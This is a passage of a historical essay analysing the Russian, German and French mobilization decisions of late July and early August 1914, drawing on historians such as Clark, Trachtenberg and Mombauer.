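These difficulties were real, but the staff had had time to address them. The war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, had pressed for military measures during the Balkan crisis in November 1912, so the generals knew that the government might want to threaten Austria-Hungary without provoking Germany. Twenty months later they still had no workable plan for doing so. Not every troop movement was fixed in advance, however. Krivopalov notes that at the height of the deployment the high command was still deciding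 which of the two fronts to send some troops to, though redirecting units that had already mobilized was easier than changing whom to call up.

The army sent out the partial order around midnight on 29 July and replaced it with the general one about eighteen hours later. General mobilization then went ahead without the breakdown the staff had feared, but this does not settle the question, because most reservists would barely have had time to see the first order.

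The staff was probably right that a week of partial mobilization would have left Russia dangerously exposed if Germany had attacked. That danger did not oblige Russia to order general mobilization on 30 July, because the government could have issued neither order and stayed in the Period Preparatory to War, which was already saving the army some time in every western district. The drawback was political, because Sazonov wanted to put visible pressure on Vienna and secret preparations could not do that.

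### Jagow's assurance

On 27 July the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, told the British ambassador that Germany would not mobilize if Russia mobilized only in the south, but would have to if Russia mobilized in the north. He gave a similar assurance to Jules Cambon, the French ambassador. But he warned the British ambassador that Russia's system was so complicated that it might be hard to tell exactly where Russia was mobilizing.

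Jagow's words made partial mobilization look safer than it was. A day earlier, the German military attaché in St Petersburg, Major Bernhard von Eggeling, had told Sukhomlinov that mobilizing even against Austria-Hungary alone would be very dangerous. According to a wartime British text excerpted by Books of Jeremiah, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg complained on 28 July that Russian mobilization in the south was endangering his efforts to get Vienna and St Petersburg to talk. On 30 July, when Cambon reminded Jagow of his assurance, Jagow admitted giving it but said it had not been a firm commitment. He added that Germany's generals regarded any delay as a loss of strength.

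Even if Jagow had kept his word, the arrangement might not have lasted. Rauchensteiner writes in *The First World War* that Berchtold, apparently under Conrad's influence, thought Austria-Hungary had to respond to Russia's partial mobilization. Once Austria-Hungary called up its whole army, Russia would have found it much harder to leave the Warsaw district at peace strength.

### 29 July: the tsar changes his mind

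The hour-by-hour record of the next two days comes largely from the diary Baron Moritz Schilling kept at the Russian Foreign Ministry and from Dobrorolsky's later account.

On the evening of 28 July, after Austria-Hungary's declaration of war, Sazonov informed the other governments that Russia would mobilize the four districts the next day. Yanushkevich meanwhile had two orders drawn up, one partial and one general, so that the army could issue either.

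On the morning of 29 July, Yanushkevich gave Dobrorolsky a general mobilization order signed by the tsar. Dobrorolsky still needed the signatures of the ministers of war, the navy and the interior, and he spent much of the day going from one to another. At about 3 p.m. Yanushkevich gave Eggeling his word of honour that Russia had not yet mobilized anywhere. This was literally true but badly misleading, because Yanushkevich had the signed order.

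Early that evening the German ambassador, Count Friedrich Pourtalès, gave Sazonov a warning from Bethmann Hollweg that if Russia continued its military measures, Germany would have to mobilize, and a European war could then hardly be avoided. Sazonov concluded that Germany would not tolerate partial mobilization either, so he saw little reason to stop at it. News had also arrived that Austro-Hungarian guns were shelling Belgrade. Sazonov, Sukhomlinov and Yanushkevich agreed that Russia should mobilize fully, and the tsar consented by telephone.

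At about 9.30 p.m., clerks at the central telegraph office were typing copies of the general mobilization order when Yanushkevich telephoned Dobrorolsky there and told him to wait. The tsar had received a telegram from Kaiser Wilhelm II, who offered to help Russia and Austria-Hungary reach an understanding and warned that threatening measures by Russia would bring on the disaster he and Nicholas both wanted to avoid. Nicholas cancelled general mobilization and ordered partial mobilization instead. The telegrams to the four districts went out around midnight.

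At 1.20 a.m. Nicholas wired back to the Kaiser that Russia had decided five days earlier on the military measures now in force, as a defence against Austria-Hungary's preparations. He seems to have meant this as reassurance, but the Kaiser took it as an admission that Russia had a five-day start.

In the early hours Sazonov also gave Pourtalès a written proposal. Russia would stop its military preparations if Austria-Hungary recognized that its quarrel with Serbia concerned Europe as a whole, and dropped the demands that violated Serbia's sovereignty. Later that day Jagow replied that Vienna could not accept this.

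### 30 July: Sazonov's audience

At about 11 a.m. Sazonov, Sukhomlinov and Yanushkevich met again. The two generals telephoned the tsar and asked him to restore the general order. He refused and tried to end the call, but Yanushkevich got him to speak to Sazonov, and the tsar agreed to see Sazonov at 3 p.m. Yanushkevich asked Sazonov to telephone him straight away if the tsar agreed to restore the order. He said he would then smash his telephone so that nobody could call to cancel it again.

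Sazonov spoke to Nicholas for almost an hour at Peterhof, the summer palace outside the capital. He argued that Germany had decided on war, since it had rejected every proposal for a settlement, and that Russia should make sure it was ready instead of worrying that its preparations might provoke a war. Nicholas said that he did not want to be responsible for sending thousands of men to their deaths, but he eventually agreed to general mobilization.

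Sazonov telephoned Yanushkevich at about 4 p.m. and told him he could now smash his telephone. Dobrorolsky collected the ministers' signatures again, and the telegraph office began sending the order at about six. According to HistoryNet, railway staff across the empire threw civilian freight out of boxcars, prepared passenger cars for soldiers and called locomotives back from the Polish frontier. Guards went out to railheads and bridges. The first official day of mobilization was 31 July.

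Nicholas did not believe he had started a war. In a telegram on 31 July, reproduced in Mental Floss' *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia*, he gave the Kaiser his solemn word that Russian troops would take no provocative action while negotiations with Austria-Hungary continued. The next day he accepted that Germany was obliged to mobilize and asked the Kaiser for the same guarantee.

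Nicholas could keep his promise because Russia's army could mobilize and then wait behind its own frontier. Krivopalov argues that soldiers understood only in the 1920s that mobilization was politically irreversible, but Nicholas's father had accepted Boisdeffre's view of mobilization in 1892.

### What each man thought delay would cost

| Person | What he wanted on 30 July | What he thought delay would cost |
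|---|---|---|
| Yanushkevich | General mobilization at once | Confusion in the call-up and a weak defence if Germany attacked |
| Dobrorolsky | General mobilization without a partial one first | The disruption of the plan that his section had prepared |
| Sukhomlinov | General mobilization at once | Officially, the same military risks that worried Yanushkevich |
| Sazonov | General mobilization, after preferring a partial one until the evening of 29 July | Russia would be unprepared for a war that he now thought certain |
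| Nicholas II | More time for the Kaiser's mediation | Less than haste would, because haste might cause a war |

War Minister Sukhomlinov's position is the hardest to interpret. Marc Trachtenberg, in the forum with Jervis and colleagues, points out that Sukhomlinov took a hard line in meetings while trying to let Sazonov know through informal channels how weak Russia was. The evidence comes from memoirs published in 1973, so it needs some caution.

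The tsar's change of mind delayed general mobilization by about twenty hours. Russian troops invaded East Prussia on 17 August, the eighteenth day of mobilization, before the whole army had assembled. The lost hours could have delayed that attack by less than a day at most. The generals had more reason to fear that Germany would mobilize while a partial mobilization occupied Russia for several days.

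### Did Russia's secret measures make war more likely?

Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), argues that the decisions of 24 and 25 July "greatly increased the likelihood of a general European war". Trachtenberg largely agrees. German plans depended on Russia mobilizing slowly, so Russian leaders knew that Germany might react if it learned of their preparations. They would not have needed secrecy if they had thought the measures harmless. On 29 July Sazonov assured Pourtalès that Russia was taking "no steps" against Germany, although the preparatory measures had been under way for three days in the districts facing Germany.

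A Russian military document from November 1912 makes this look deliberate. It recommends "clever diplomatic negotiations" to "lull to sleep as much as possible the enemy's fears" while Russia prepared. German forces captured the document during the war, and German writers published it soon afterwards, when Germany had strong reason to shift the blame. The document is good evidence that Russian officers had considered using diplomacy as cover, but it cannot show that Sazonov was doing so twenty months later.

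Sazonov sent conflicting messages about Russia's willingness to compromise. On 27 July he spoke to Pourtalès of building a "golden bridge" for Austria-Hungary and of teaching Serbia a lesson while respecting its sovereignty. At about the same time, he told his ambassador in Paris that Russia would reject any pressure to moderate its position. Trachtenberg suspects Sazonov may have been playing for time, but concedes that it is still unclear what he would have offered in a negotiation.

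Dobrorolsky ran the mobilization section and did not make policy. He is a valuable witness to how the section worked in late July, but a much weaker one to what Sazonov or the tsar intended. In an article published in 1923, he wrote that after the decisions of 24 July "the war was already a decided thing", and that the later telegrams between Russia and Germany were only staging for a historical drama. Trachtenberg quotes this but thinks it may be too extreme. Dobrorolsky was writing in exile, nine years later, and knew how the crisis had ended. His claim also fits badly with his own experience on 29 July, when the tsar stopped him from sending the general order. In the same article, he remarked that war could have been avoided if other men had led the Russian army.

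Sean McMeekin makes a broader accusation in *The Russian Origins of the First World War* (2011). According to the Claremont Review of Books, he argues that Russian leaders' ambition to partition the Ottoman Empire drove the war. The programme the review describes dates from November 1914, three months after the war began. Russia's interest in the Turkish Straits was much older, but war aims adopted after the fighting started are poor evidence of why it mobilized in July.

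Other historians see Russia mainly as reacting to Austria-Hungary and Germany. Dominic Lieven places most of the responsibility for the immediate crisis on Vienna and Berlin, though he also describes how Russia's educated classes pressed the government to support the Slavs. The British text excerpted by Books of Jeremiah stresses that Vienna had refused both direct talks with Russia and British mediation before it heard of any Russian mobilization. The text is wartime advocacy, but this sequence counters the claim that Russian mobilization caused those refusals. Vandenbroeck, on a personal history website, adds that nobody in St Petersburg knew in July 1914 that agents of a foreign government had supplied the weapons used to kill Franz Ferdinand. The ultimatum would therefore have looked more like a pretext to Russian ministers.

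Two of Trachtenberg's critics in the forum, Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker, reject his comparison between Russian and German thinking. Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia, while Russia mobilized because it expected war within days. On this view, it matters little who mobilized first. Schuker adds that in Russia preventive-war thinking was largely confined to the military, which had little political power. The events of 30 July partly support him, since the tsar turned down his generals and gave way only to his foreign minister, Sazonov, though Sazonov was by then making the generals' case.

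Clark and Trachtenberg argue persuasively that the secret measures raised the danger of war and that Russian leaders knew it. The evidence that those leaders wanted a European war is much weaker. A government still hoping for a settlement could have taken the same steps, and hidden them, because it feared mobilizing too slowly.

Trachtenberg also complicates his own case by showing that Russian military pressure helped start serious diplomacy as well as end it. Germany had long assumed that Russia was bluffing. Bethmann Hollweg did not press Austria-Hungary to accept a negotiated solution until about 3 a.m. on 30 July, after he had learned of Russia's partial mobilization. Russia began sending out its general mobilization order about fifteen hours later, before Vienna had agreed to anything.

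## Germany: a war plan that began with an attack

Russia could call up its army and hold it behind the frontier, as Nicholas II promised the Kaiser on 31 July, but Germany had no plan for doing the same. Germany ordered general mobilization on 1 August, entered Luxembourg the next day and attacked the Belgian city of Liège on 4 August, before most of its soldiers had boarded trains to the frontier. The General Staff planned it this way because it hoped to defeat France before Russia was ready to fight.

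### Forty days to beat France

Alfred von Schlieffen, who headed the General Staff from 1891 to the end of 1905, assumed that Germany would have to fight France and Russia together and lacked the men to attack both. *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (Stein, 2021) summarizes the answer Schlieffen left his successor in a memorandum of December 1905. Nearly the whole army would march through Belgium and the Netherlands, pass around the fortresses on the French border, and destroy the French army south-west of Paris about forty days after mobilization. The railways would then carry the troops east for a second campaign, which Schlieffen never worked out.

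His successor, the younger Helmuth von Moltke, changed the plan but kept the order of the two campaigns. Annika Mombauer quotes his reasons in a chapter of *The Schlieffen Plan* (2014), edited by Ehlert, Epkenhans and Gross. Moltke thought France had few reserves of men and could hardly continue a long war after losing the first great battles, while Russia could lose a battle, retreat into its vast interior and fight on for as long as it liked.

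The route through Belgium was also meant to save time. On 5 August 1914 Moltke told the Bavarian envoy in Berlin that attacking France directly from German soil would have taken three months, and that by then Russia would have been too far ahead. Compared with Schlieffen's forty days, this means the General Staff expected the Belgian route to save about seven weeks.

The plan therefore depended on Russia mobilizing slowly, because every week Russia saved left Germany a week less to defeat France. This looked fairly safe in 1905, when defeat and revolution had crippled the Russian army, but Germany's advantage shrank from about 1910. Stein writes that German intelligence saw Russian mobilization speeding up, and that the General Staff expected Russia to be strong enough by 1917 at the latest to leave Germany almost no prospect of victory.

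Germany had little time in 1914. Mobilization began on 2 August, so the fortieth day was 10 September. Russian troops invaded East Prussia on 17 August, three days after the last German fighting troops had left their trains in the west. Moltke had left one army, the Eighth, to meet them.

Moltke doubted his own plan. Stein finds that he came to expect a long war whatever happened in France, and he tried without success to make the War Ministry stockpile for one. He kept the plan because he saw no better one and thought that Germany's chances would only get worse. In December 1912 he said of a future war, "the sooner, the better", a remark that is important in the later argument over preventive war.

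### Dropping the eastern plan

Until 1913 the General Staff also prepared a second set of orders, the Great Eastern Deployment, which would have sent most of the army against Russia. According to an article from the University of Liège, the practice began with Schlieffen, who kept one plan against France and another against Russia so that the army would be ready for whichever war German diplomacy produced. Moltke stopped updating the eastern plan in April 1913.

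Moltke's reasons for the decision appear in his notes on a memorandum that the retired Schlieffen wrote in December 1912. He wrote that if Austria-Hungary and Russia went to war, France and Russia would mobilize at the same time and both would be Germany's enemies. An eastern deployment made sense only if France stood aside for the first few weeks, and he did not believe it would. The Franco-Russian convention of 1892 gave him good reason for this view.

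The Swiss historian Adolf Gasser saw the cancellation of the eastern plan as proof that Moltke had decided to attack France and Russia in 1914 or, at the latest, 1915. Ulrich Trumpener objects in *War Premeditated?* (1976) that this case rests entirely on circumstantial evidence. A staff certain of a war on two fronts would have dropped the plan whether or not it wanted that war. Whatever the motive, the cancellation meant that from April 1913, if a Balkan quarrel brought in Russia, Germany would enter the war by invading Belgium.

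### Why Liège could not wait

Schlieffen's route had crossed the southern Netherlands. Moltke removed that stretch because he feared a British blockade and wanted to keep the Netherlands neutral as a "windpipe" for German trade. His First and Second Armies, about 600,000 men with their horses and supplies, now had to pass through a gap only a few kilometres wide between Aachen and the Dutch border. Liège and its ring of twelve forts lay just beyond, and the army needed the railways through the city.

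Moltke decided to take Liège by surprise at the very start, preferably before Germany had declared war. Under his instructions for 1913–14, the First Army would cross Dutch territory after all if Liège had not fallen by the twelfth day of mobilization.

The attack on Liège began on 4 August, the third day of mobilization. German troops were in the city by 7 August, although the forts survived the first assault. After ordering mobilization, the German government therefore had three days before its army attacked Liège and only one before its army entered Luxembourg.

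Mombauer points out that these early marches made a last-minute settlement impossible, which the military leaders did not necessarily regret. The civilians had at least known about Belgium. In December 1912 Moltke told Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg in writing that an attack on France would mean violating Belgian neutrality, though the passage Mombauer quotes does not mention a surprise attack in the first days. Jarausch's *The Illusion of Limited War* (1969, reprinted 2012) concludes that Bethmann knew the plan in outline but did not grasp what it would do to his diplomacy. The Foreign Office tried and failed to have the plan changed in 1913.

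### Was there a Schlieffen Plan?

Terence Zuber, a former US Army major, rejects much of this account. He argued in a 1999 article, and then in *Inventing the Schlieffen Plan*, that the 1905 memorandum had never been a war plan. He says General Staff officers invented the "Schlieffen Plan" after the war so they could blame defeat on Moltke for spoiling a perfect design. Zuber also holds that Germany's actual planning was flexible and basically defensive, and that in 1914 Germany was responding to the offensive plans of France and Russia.

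Gaps in the records make this kind of argument possible. An Allied air raid destroyed the army archive at Potsdam in the last days of the Second World War, and the memorandum was not published until 1956, by Gerhard Ritter. Zuber counts sixteen journal articles, totaling 290 pages, in the debate he started.

Mombauer answers Zuber mainly with evidence from before and during the war. Moltke compared his own plan with Schlieffen's in November 1914 and again in July 1915. Wilhelm Groener, the head of the Railway Section, wrote in his diary during the Battle of the Marne in September 1914 that the late Schlieffen's plan had "temporarily been mislaid". These references are hard to reconcile with Zuber's claim that the plan was invented in 1919. Zuber also explains the attack on Liège as a response to British warnings in 1912, but Mombauer shows that the General Staff already had a plan for it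 in 1910.

Zuber is partly right. Mombauer agrees that the foolproof version of the plan was a post-war legend, and German armies did begin the war on the defensive in Lorraine and East Prussia. But they did so to let other armies attack through Belgium. Stein reports that much of the historical profession rejected Zuber's interpretation, though the dispute brought previously unknown sources to light. Whatever Schlieffen intended in 1905, the army's only deployment orders in 1914 were Moltke's.

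### What Berlin knew about Russia

Because the plan depended on Russia mobilizing slowly, the General Staff needed to know exactly how far Russian preparations had advanced. To trace what the staff learned, Trumpener used the daily intelligence summaries that survive in Stuttgart and an unpublished history by Friedrich Gempp, who ran the army's intelligence post at Königsberg in 1914.

Major Walter Nicolai's secret service sent instructions to its frontier officers on 25 July. It also sent "tension travellers" into Russia to report what they saw during the crisis. One of them was an executive of a London company. On 26 July the General Staff set up a board to assess the reports, and from the next day the board summarized them each afternoon at about four o'clock.

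| Date | What Germans reported or believed | What Russia had done |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July | Russia has issued mobilization orders for Kiev and Odessa | Begun the Period Preparatory to War the day before, with no mobilization order |
| 29 July | Russia is preparing twelve corps in the south and taking similar measures opposite Germany | Continued the preparatory measures; ordered partial mobilization around midnight |
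| 30 July | Troop trains are moving from Kiev towards the Austrian border; martial law is in force at Kovno, Grodno, Riga and elsewhere | Begun partial mobilization; sent out the general order from about 6 p.m. |
| 31 July | Russia has ordered general mobilization, which Berlin doubts at first and then confirms | Reached the first official day of general mobilization |

The Germans noticed the first Russian measures within about a day, but they were less good at identifying them. The error of 27 July came mainly from Major Eggeling, the military attaché in St Petersburg. Trumpener defends him by noting that the French attaché told Paris the same thing. The Period Preparatory to War would have looked much like mobilization to an observer at a railway station.

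The General Staff in Berlin, which had earlier believed in a Russian mobilization that had not happened, was sceptical when news of the general mobilization arrived. The generals on the border were readier to believe it. On the morning of 30 July General Hermann von François, who had just ridden along the frontier, telegraphed his wife in code that the "music" was about to start. The tsar did not agree to restore the order for general mobilization until that afternoon.

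Pourtalès's telegram confirming Russia's general mobilization reached Berlin around noon on 31 July, according to Mental Floss. Jarausch puts the confirmation at nine in the morning, perhaps because reports from the border arrived before the telegram. By either account, Berlin was sure of the mobilization within about eighteen hours of the first telegrams.

### Moltke's memorandum on the cost of waiting

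Moltke (1914), in *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, set out the General Staff's view in a memorandum for Bethmann dated 29 July, which is mostly a political argument. Austria-Hungary had called up eight corps to punish Serbia. Moltke argued that if they marched, Russia would threaten them with a much larger force, so Austria-Hungary would have to mobilize the other half of its army. This would make a clash with Russia inevitable, and Germany would have to mobilize to save its ally. Russia would then call up its remaining districts and claim that Germany was attacking it, and France would join the war under its treaty with Russia.

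Moltke expected the resulting war to destroy almost all of European civilization for decades. Yet he treated each government's next move as automatic, barring a "last-minute miracle". He did not consider whether Germany might hold Austria-Hungary back, or whether two armies might mobilize and face each other without fighting.

He turned to timing only at the end. He argued that Russia and France were preparing without openly mobilizing, so they would be able to mobilize faster than Germany when the moment came. The military situation was becoming "less and less favorable by the day", so he wanted to know as soon as possible whether Russia and France would risk a war. He did not ask for a mobilization order or estimate how much a day's delay would harm Germany.

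Moltke's fear had a real basis, because Germany had ordered nothing comparable to the Russian measures. But his memorandum exaggerated Russia's speed. He claimed that Russia would be ready to advance a few days after announcing mobilization, when it needed more than two weeks. The memorandum is still good evidence of how pressing the danger seemed to Moltke, whose war plan had a forty-day timetable.

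### Bethmann's appeal to Vienna

Jarausch bases much of his account of Bethmann on the diary of Kurt Riezler, the chancellor's assistant. In the diary, Bethmann hoped for a quick local war in which Austria-Hungary would defeat Serbia. He was willing to risk a continental war against Russia and France but dreaded one that included Britain. On 23 July Riezler recorded Bethmann's view that war, if it came, would result from Russian mobilization. Germany could hardly go on negotiating after that, because it would have to "strike immediately" to have any chance of winning. The civilian chancellor had thus accepted the General Staff's reasoning about the need for speed a week before the Russian order.

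On 29 July the generals pressed for immediate mobilization. Bethmann held them off by arguing that Britain might stay out if Russia mobilized first. In return they had him send warnings to Russia and France, including the one that helped persuade Sazonov that partial mobilization was pointless.

That evening Bethmann tried to secure British neutrality. He told the ambassador, Sir Edward Goschen, that Germany would take no French territory in Europe if it won. He gave no such promise about French colonies, and guaranteed Belgium's borders only if Belgium did not side against Germany. British officials inferred that Germany intended to march through Belgium. Then a telegram arrived from the German ambassador in London, Prince Lichnowsky, warning that Britain would remain free to act. Foreign Secretary Jagow admitted to Goschen the next morning that Bethmann would not have made the offer if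 the telegram had come a few hours earlier.

In the early hours of 30 July Bethmann appealed to Vienna to accept British mediation and stop at Belgrade. He wrote that Germany would honour the alliance but refused to be "drawn lightly into a world conflagration" by an ally that ignored its advice. Jarausch thinks the growing likelihood of British intervention prompted this appeal, while Trachtenberg emphasizes Russia's partial mobilization. Both pieces of news reached Berlin within the same few hours, so their effects cannot be fully separated, but the failed bargain with Goschen suggests that the news about Britain was the greater shock.

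Later that day Bethmann told the Prussian ministers that the government had lost control and "the landslide has begun", but that he would keep urging restraint until Vienna refused. Berchtold would not compromise. Meanwhile Moltke, without authority, telegraphed Conrad and urged him to mobilize against Russia. Berchtold received the conflicting advice and asked who governed in Berlin. The German generals also wanted a deadline for deciding on their own mobilization, and Bethmann agreed to settle the question by noon on 31 July.

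### Imminent danger of war

Bethmann was meeting Moltke and the war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, when Pourtalès's telegram arrived. The three men agreed at once that the Kaiser should proclaim the "state of imminent danger of war", the public warning stage that came before German mobilization.

The proclamation let the army guard the borders and railways, recall men on leave and prepare its transport. It did not call up the mass of reservists or start the concentration trains. It resembled Russia's Period Preparatory to War in this respect, but Russia had begun its measures in secret and continued them for days. Germany announced its measures openly and moved to full mobilization the next day. A longer warning period might have recovered some of the time Moltke thought he was losing. But on 30 July Bethmann had agreed only to "purely defensive measures", because he wanted Russia to be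 seen to act first.

Germany then sent ultimatums to Russia and France that afternoon and evening. Jagow told Goschen that Russia had twelve hours to countermand its mobilization against both Germany and Austria-Hungary, or Germany would mobilize too, according to Goschen's report, printed in The Lonsdale Battalion's *A Popular History of The Great War*. Goschen asked for another attempt at mediation, and Jagow answered that Germany could consider nothing until Russia had replied.

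The words "and Austria" made the demand much harder to accept. Four days earlier Jagow had said that Germany would not mobilize if Russia mobilized only in the south. Now Russia would have had to stand down completely, rather than return to partial mobilization, while Austria-Hungary was still fighting Serbia and had just ordered general mobilization itself.

Russia did not comply. On 1 August the Kaiser signed the mobilization order, reproduced in GHDI's online collection of German historical documents as *The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)*. It directed the army and navy to prepare for war under their mobilization plans, with 2 August as the first day. Those plans sent most of the army towards France and Belgium, which the order does not name. That evening Germany declared war on Russia, although it planned to fight France first.

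### Was Bethmann trying to stop the war?

Bethmann's supporters can point to his private appeal of 30 July, in which he threatened an ally that Germany could not easily do without. He resisted the generals for two days, and on the evening of 30 July he was still telling the Bavarian envoy that he had not given up hope of peace if Vienna agreed. Jarausch accepts that by then Bethmann was desperate to prevent a world war.

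Other evidence suggests that Bethmann was preparing a case against Russia. When he forwarded the plan for a halt in Belgrade on 28 July, he told his ambassador in Vienna that responsibility for any wider war must in all circumstances fall on Russia. He also wrote to the Kaiser that Russia "must ruthlessly be put into the wrong". He had a domestic reason for this, because the Social Democrats, the largest party in the Reichstag, might oppose a war of aggression but would probably support a defensive one. He stopped the army from arresting their leaders and confided in one of their deputies, Albert Südekum, who assured him that the party planned no strikes or sabotage.

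Fritz Fischer went further and argued that Berlin had aimed at a showdown from the start. In the forum with Jervis and colleagues, Trachtenberg replies that Fischer underestimates how much the Germans were reacting to Russian moves. He also offers a simpler explanation for Bethmann's late change of course, which is that each side in a contest of nerve has a reason to save its concessions until war is very close.

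Riezler's diary cannot settle the matter, because he took no notes at the height of the crisis and wrote his summary on 15 August, when Germany was already at war and its leaders were calling the war defensive.

The two readings are partly compatible, because waiting for Russia to mobilize first gave diplomacy a little more time and also let Germany blame Russia if diplomacy failed. Bethmann probably wanted to prevent a war that included Britain, but there is much less evidence that he would have accepted a diplomatic defeat for Austria-Hungary to prevent a war with Russia and France. Once Russia had ordered general mobilization, he stopped waiting and pursued the policy he had described to Riezler on 23 July.

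### The Kaiser asks to turn east

Shortly after the Kaiser signed the mobilization order, another telegram arrived from Lichnowsky, who had understood Grey to mean that Britain would guarantee French neutrality if Germany did not attack France. According to HistoryNet, Grey had spoken vaguely and had made no such offer.

Delighted, Wilhelm called back Moltke, who had already left with the signed order, and told him that Germany could now fight Russia alone and should march the whole army east. Moltke said this was impossible because nobody could improvise the deployment of millions, and the Kaiser would end up with "a disorganized mob of armed men" and no supplies. The existing arrangements had taken a year. Wilhelm answered, "Your uncle would have given me a different answer." The comparison with his uncle, the victor of 1870, hurt Moltke badly.

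Moltke also objected that the French could attack the German army from behind, according to Historydraft's *Wrong Information*, a brief online account. This fits his own record of the day, in which he recalled telling the Foreign Office years before that he had little faith in French neutrality. He had said that if Russia declared war, Germany would have to declare war on France at once unless France's attitude was beyond doubt.

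The Kaiser gave up on marching east but ordered the troops to stay out of Luxembourg until he had heard from London. He telegraphed his cousin, King George V, to accept the supposed offer. George replied that there had been a misunderstanding, and the Kaiser told Moltke he could now do what he wanted.

### Could the railways have done it?

Hermann von Staabs, a German railway general, was furious when he learned after the war what Moltke had said. He replied in *Aufmarsch nach zwei Fronten* ("Deployment on Two Fronts", 1925), an 85-page book with maps. HistoryNet reports his claim that Germany could have moved four armies, a million men, east within ten days. In the version given by Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, four of the seven western armies could have reached the east by 15 August while the other three held the French. Groener was in charge of the railways in 1914, which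 may be why Staabs heard about the exchange so late. HistoryNet wrongly gives Staabs that post.

Kaiser Wilhelm wanted the whole army to go east. Staabs addressed an easier problem, proposing to move a little over half of the western force.

His figures are at least plausible in terms of track capacity. With as many men per train as in the actual German concentration, a million men would have needed about 3,600 trains, or 360 a day for ten days. About seven double-track lines could have carried that many, and Germany had thirteen in the west. Cvetkovski's 32 lines towards the Russian border included Austro-Hungarian ones, and not all would have had double track.

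The troops also needed a timetable, and on 1 August no current one existed. The General Staff had stopped updating its eastern plan sixteen months earlier, and the army had grown considerably since then, though HistoryNet writes as though the plan was ready. Even the revision of the western timetable, begun in the autumn of 1913, was unfinished. Groener's staff would have had days to draw up the kind of charts that Staabs had years to prepare. Moltke was very probably right that turning the whole army around that night would have caused chaos.

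But he could have mobilized without turning the army around that night. Reservists had to report to their regiments whichever front they were going to, and the main concentration trains did not start until the evening of 6 August. Germany could have called up its men, kept the concentration trains waiting and used those five days to find out what Britain and France would do. Moltke's own plan required only the troops bound for Luxembourg and Liège to move sooner. Holding them back would have lost Germany time against France, and perhaps the chance of surprising Liège, but it would not have wrecked the railways.

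Moltke's doubts about France were his better argument. France ordered general mobilization the same afternoon, and its alliance with Russia made neutrality unlikely. Sending an army east would have left a weaker force facing the French, perhaps for weeks. Weapons and Warfare reports that, according to the Reichstag deputy Matthias Erzberger, Moltke admitted within six months that the larger part of the army should have gone east first. By then the attack on France had failed, and Erzberger is the only source for the remark.

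The missing timetable was thus a technical obstacle on 1 August, but it resulted from a choice made in 1913. In September 1914, General Georg von Waldersee, who said he had helped create the deployment plan, wrote that one reason for the choice was that a single plan avoided "half measures". Mombauer notes that Waldersee's other reason was that without an eastern plan, politicians would be less able to interfere at the last minute and spoil the chance of a war in the west.

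## France and Britain: the cost of waiting on land and at sea

France and Britain both had political reasons to let Germany move first. Waiting was riskier for France, which bordered Germany, than for Britain, which had the Channel and the world's largest navy to protect it. France moved troops up early but stopped them short of the frontier. Britain sent its main fleet to its war station about a week before it decided to send an army abroad.

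### The covering force and the ten-kilometre line

France's Plan XVII, which the General Staff prepared in 1913 under Joffre, covered mobilization, the concentration of the armies near the border and the direction of their first attacks. The online article *1914 French mobilization* explains that the preparations would take about a fortnight, so some active troops had to protect them. This covering force had to stop a sudden German attack from disrupting the call-up and the troop trains behind it.

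In *Mémoires pour servir à l'histoire de la guerre de 1914-1918*, General Ferdinand Foch describes one sector of this screen. He commanded the 20th Corps at Nancy, close to the border, with two infantry divisions and a cavalry division. His corps recalled men on leave on 27 July and began digging field defences east of the city two days later. In *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, Van Evera (1984) dates the first French measures to 25 July and finds that they were still largely undetected on 28 July.

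On 30 July the French government ordered all troops to stay behind a line averaging ten kilometres inside the border. The British official history, *Military Operations, France and Belgium 1914* (Edmonds, 1933), explains that the aim was to avoid a frontier incident. The order named the places along the line, from Luxembourg to Switzerland, and forbade patrols to cross it on any pretext. Over the next three days the government gradually allowed more preparation but kept tight limits on where the troops could go.

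| When | What the troops could do | What they still could not do |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July, evening | March to their covering positions | Call up reservists or cross the ten-kilometre line |
| 31 July, about 6 p.m. | Deploy the full covering force and wait for its reservists | Cross the line |
| 1 August, 3.55 p.m. | Begin general mobilization | Cross the line, except against a clear attack |
| 2 August, afternoon | Move freely inside France | Cross the German frontier |

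Foch pushed against these limits. The plan allowed him about one division for covering duties. He filled that allowance with regiments from both of his divisions, so that each had its leading troops forward. He also put outposts in front of the government's line, because staying behind it would have left the hills protecting Nancy undefended. On 1 August he got permission to keep the outposts there.

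### Joffre's warning

On 31 July Joffre warned the cabinet that France would lose 15 to 20 kilometres of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. The English translation of his memoirs, which Van Evera quotes, gives a matching figure of "ten to twelve miles for each day of delay" (16 to 19 kilometres). Van Evera dates the warning to 29 July, but 31 July fits better because the government sent the covering troops forward without reservists on the evening of 30 July.

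Joffre's figure is roughly a day's march, since Edmonds counts forty miles as three marches, or about 21 kilometres each. Joffre was therefore assuming that if Germany gained a day, its troops could advance for a day without serious resistance, and the French would have to assemble that much farther back.

He also feared that Germany was already ahead. Ambassador Cambon had reported German preliminary measures on 21 July, but his dispatch did not reach Paris until 28 July. Joffre concluded that the Germans had been preparing secretly for at least seven days. At Nancy, Foch heard that the fortress of Metz was partly mobilized and that troops were getting off trains to the north. Germany had taken some precautions by then, but its first day of mobilization was 2 August, the same as France's.

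The warning was therefore never fully tested. The government deployed the full covering force on the evening of 31 July but held back general mobilization until the next afternoon, and no German army took advantage of the delay. German patrols crossed the border from 2 August and skirmished with French posts. When Foch sent detachments forward to the river Seille on 6 August, they met only weak cavalry and cyclists on most of his front. He thought France had mobilized faster than Germany. But Germany had planned to defend in Lorraine, so its caution there does not show what an attacking army could have done.

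France lost a large area in 1914, but it did so in battle, after both sides had assembled. Theatrum Belli's French military history article *Août 1914, l'offensive à outrance* describes a defeat in the Ardennes that forced the French back 25 kilometres. That was more than Joffre's estimate for a day's delay, and the whole French left wing soon began a much longer retreat. His figure was a reasonable guess at the worst that could follow a real German head start. Germany had no such head start on 31 July, so his warning exaggerated the danger of waiting one more day.

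### Letting Germany take the blame

In the forum with Jervis and colleagues, Trachtenberg quotes notes from the French cabinet meeting of 30 July: "for the sake of public opinion, let the Germans put themselves in the wrong". President Raymond Poincaré did not expect the French people to go to war happily for Serbia. His biographer John Keiger argues that he consistently tried to make France appear the injured party, so that the country would unite and Britain and Italy would support it.

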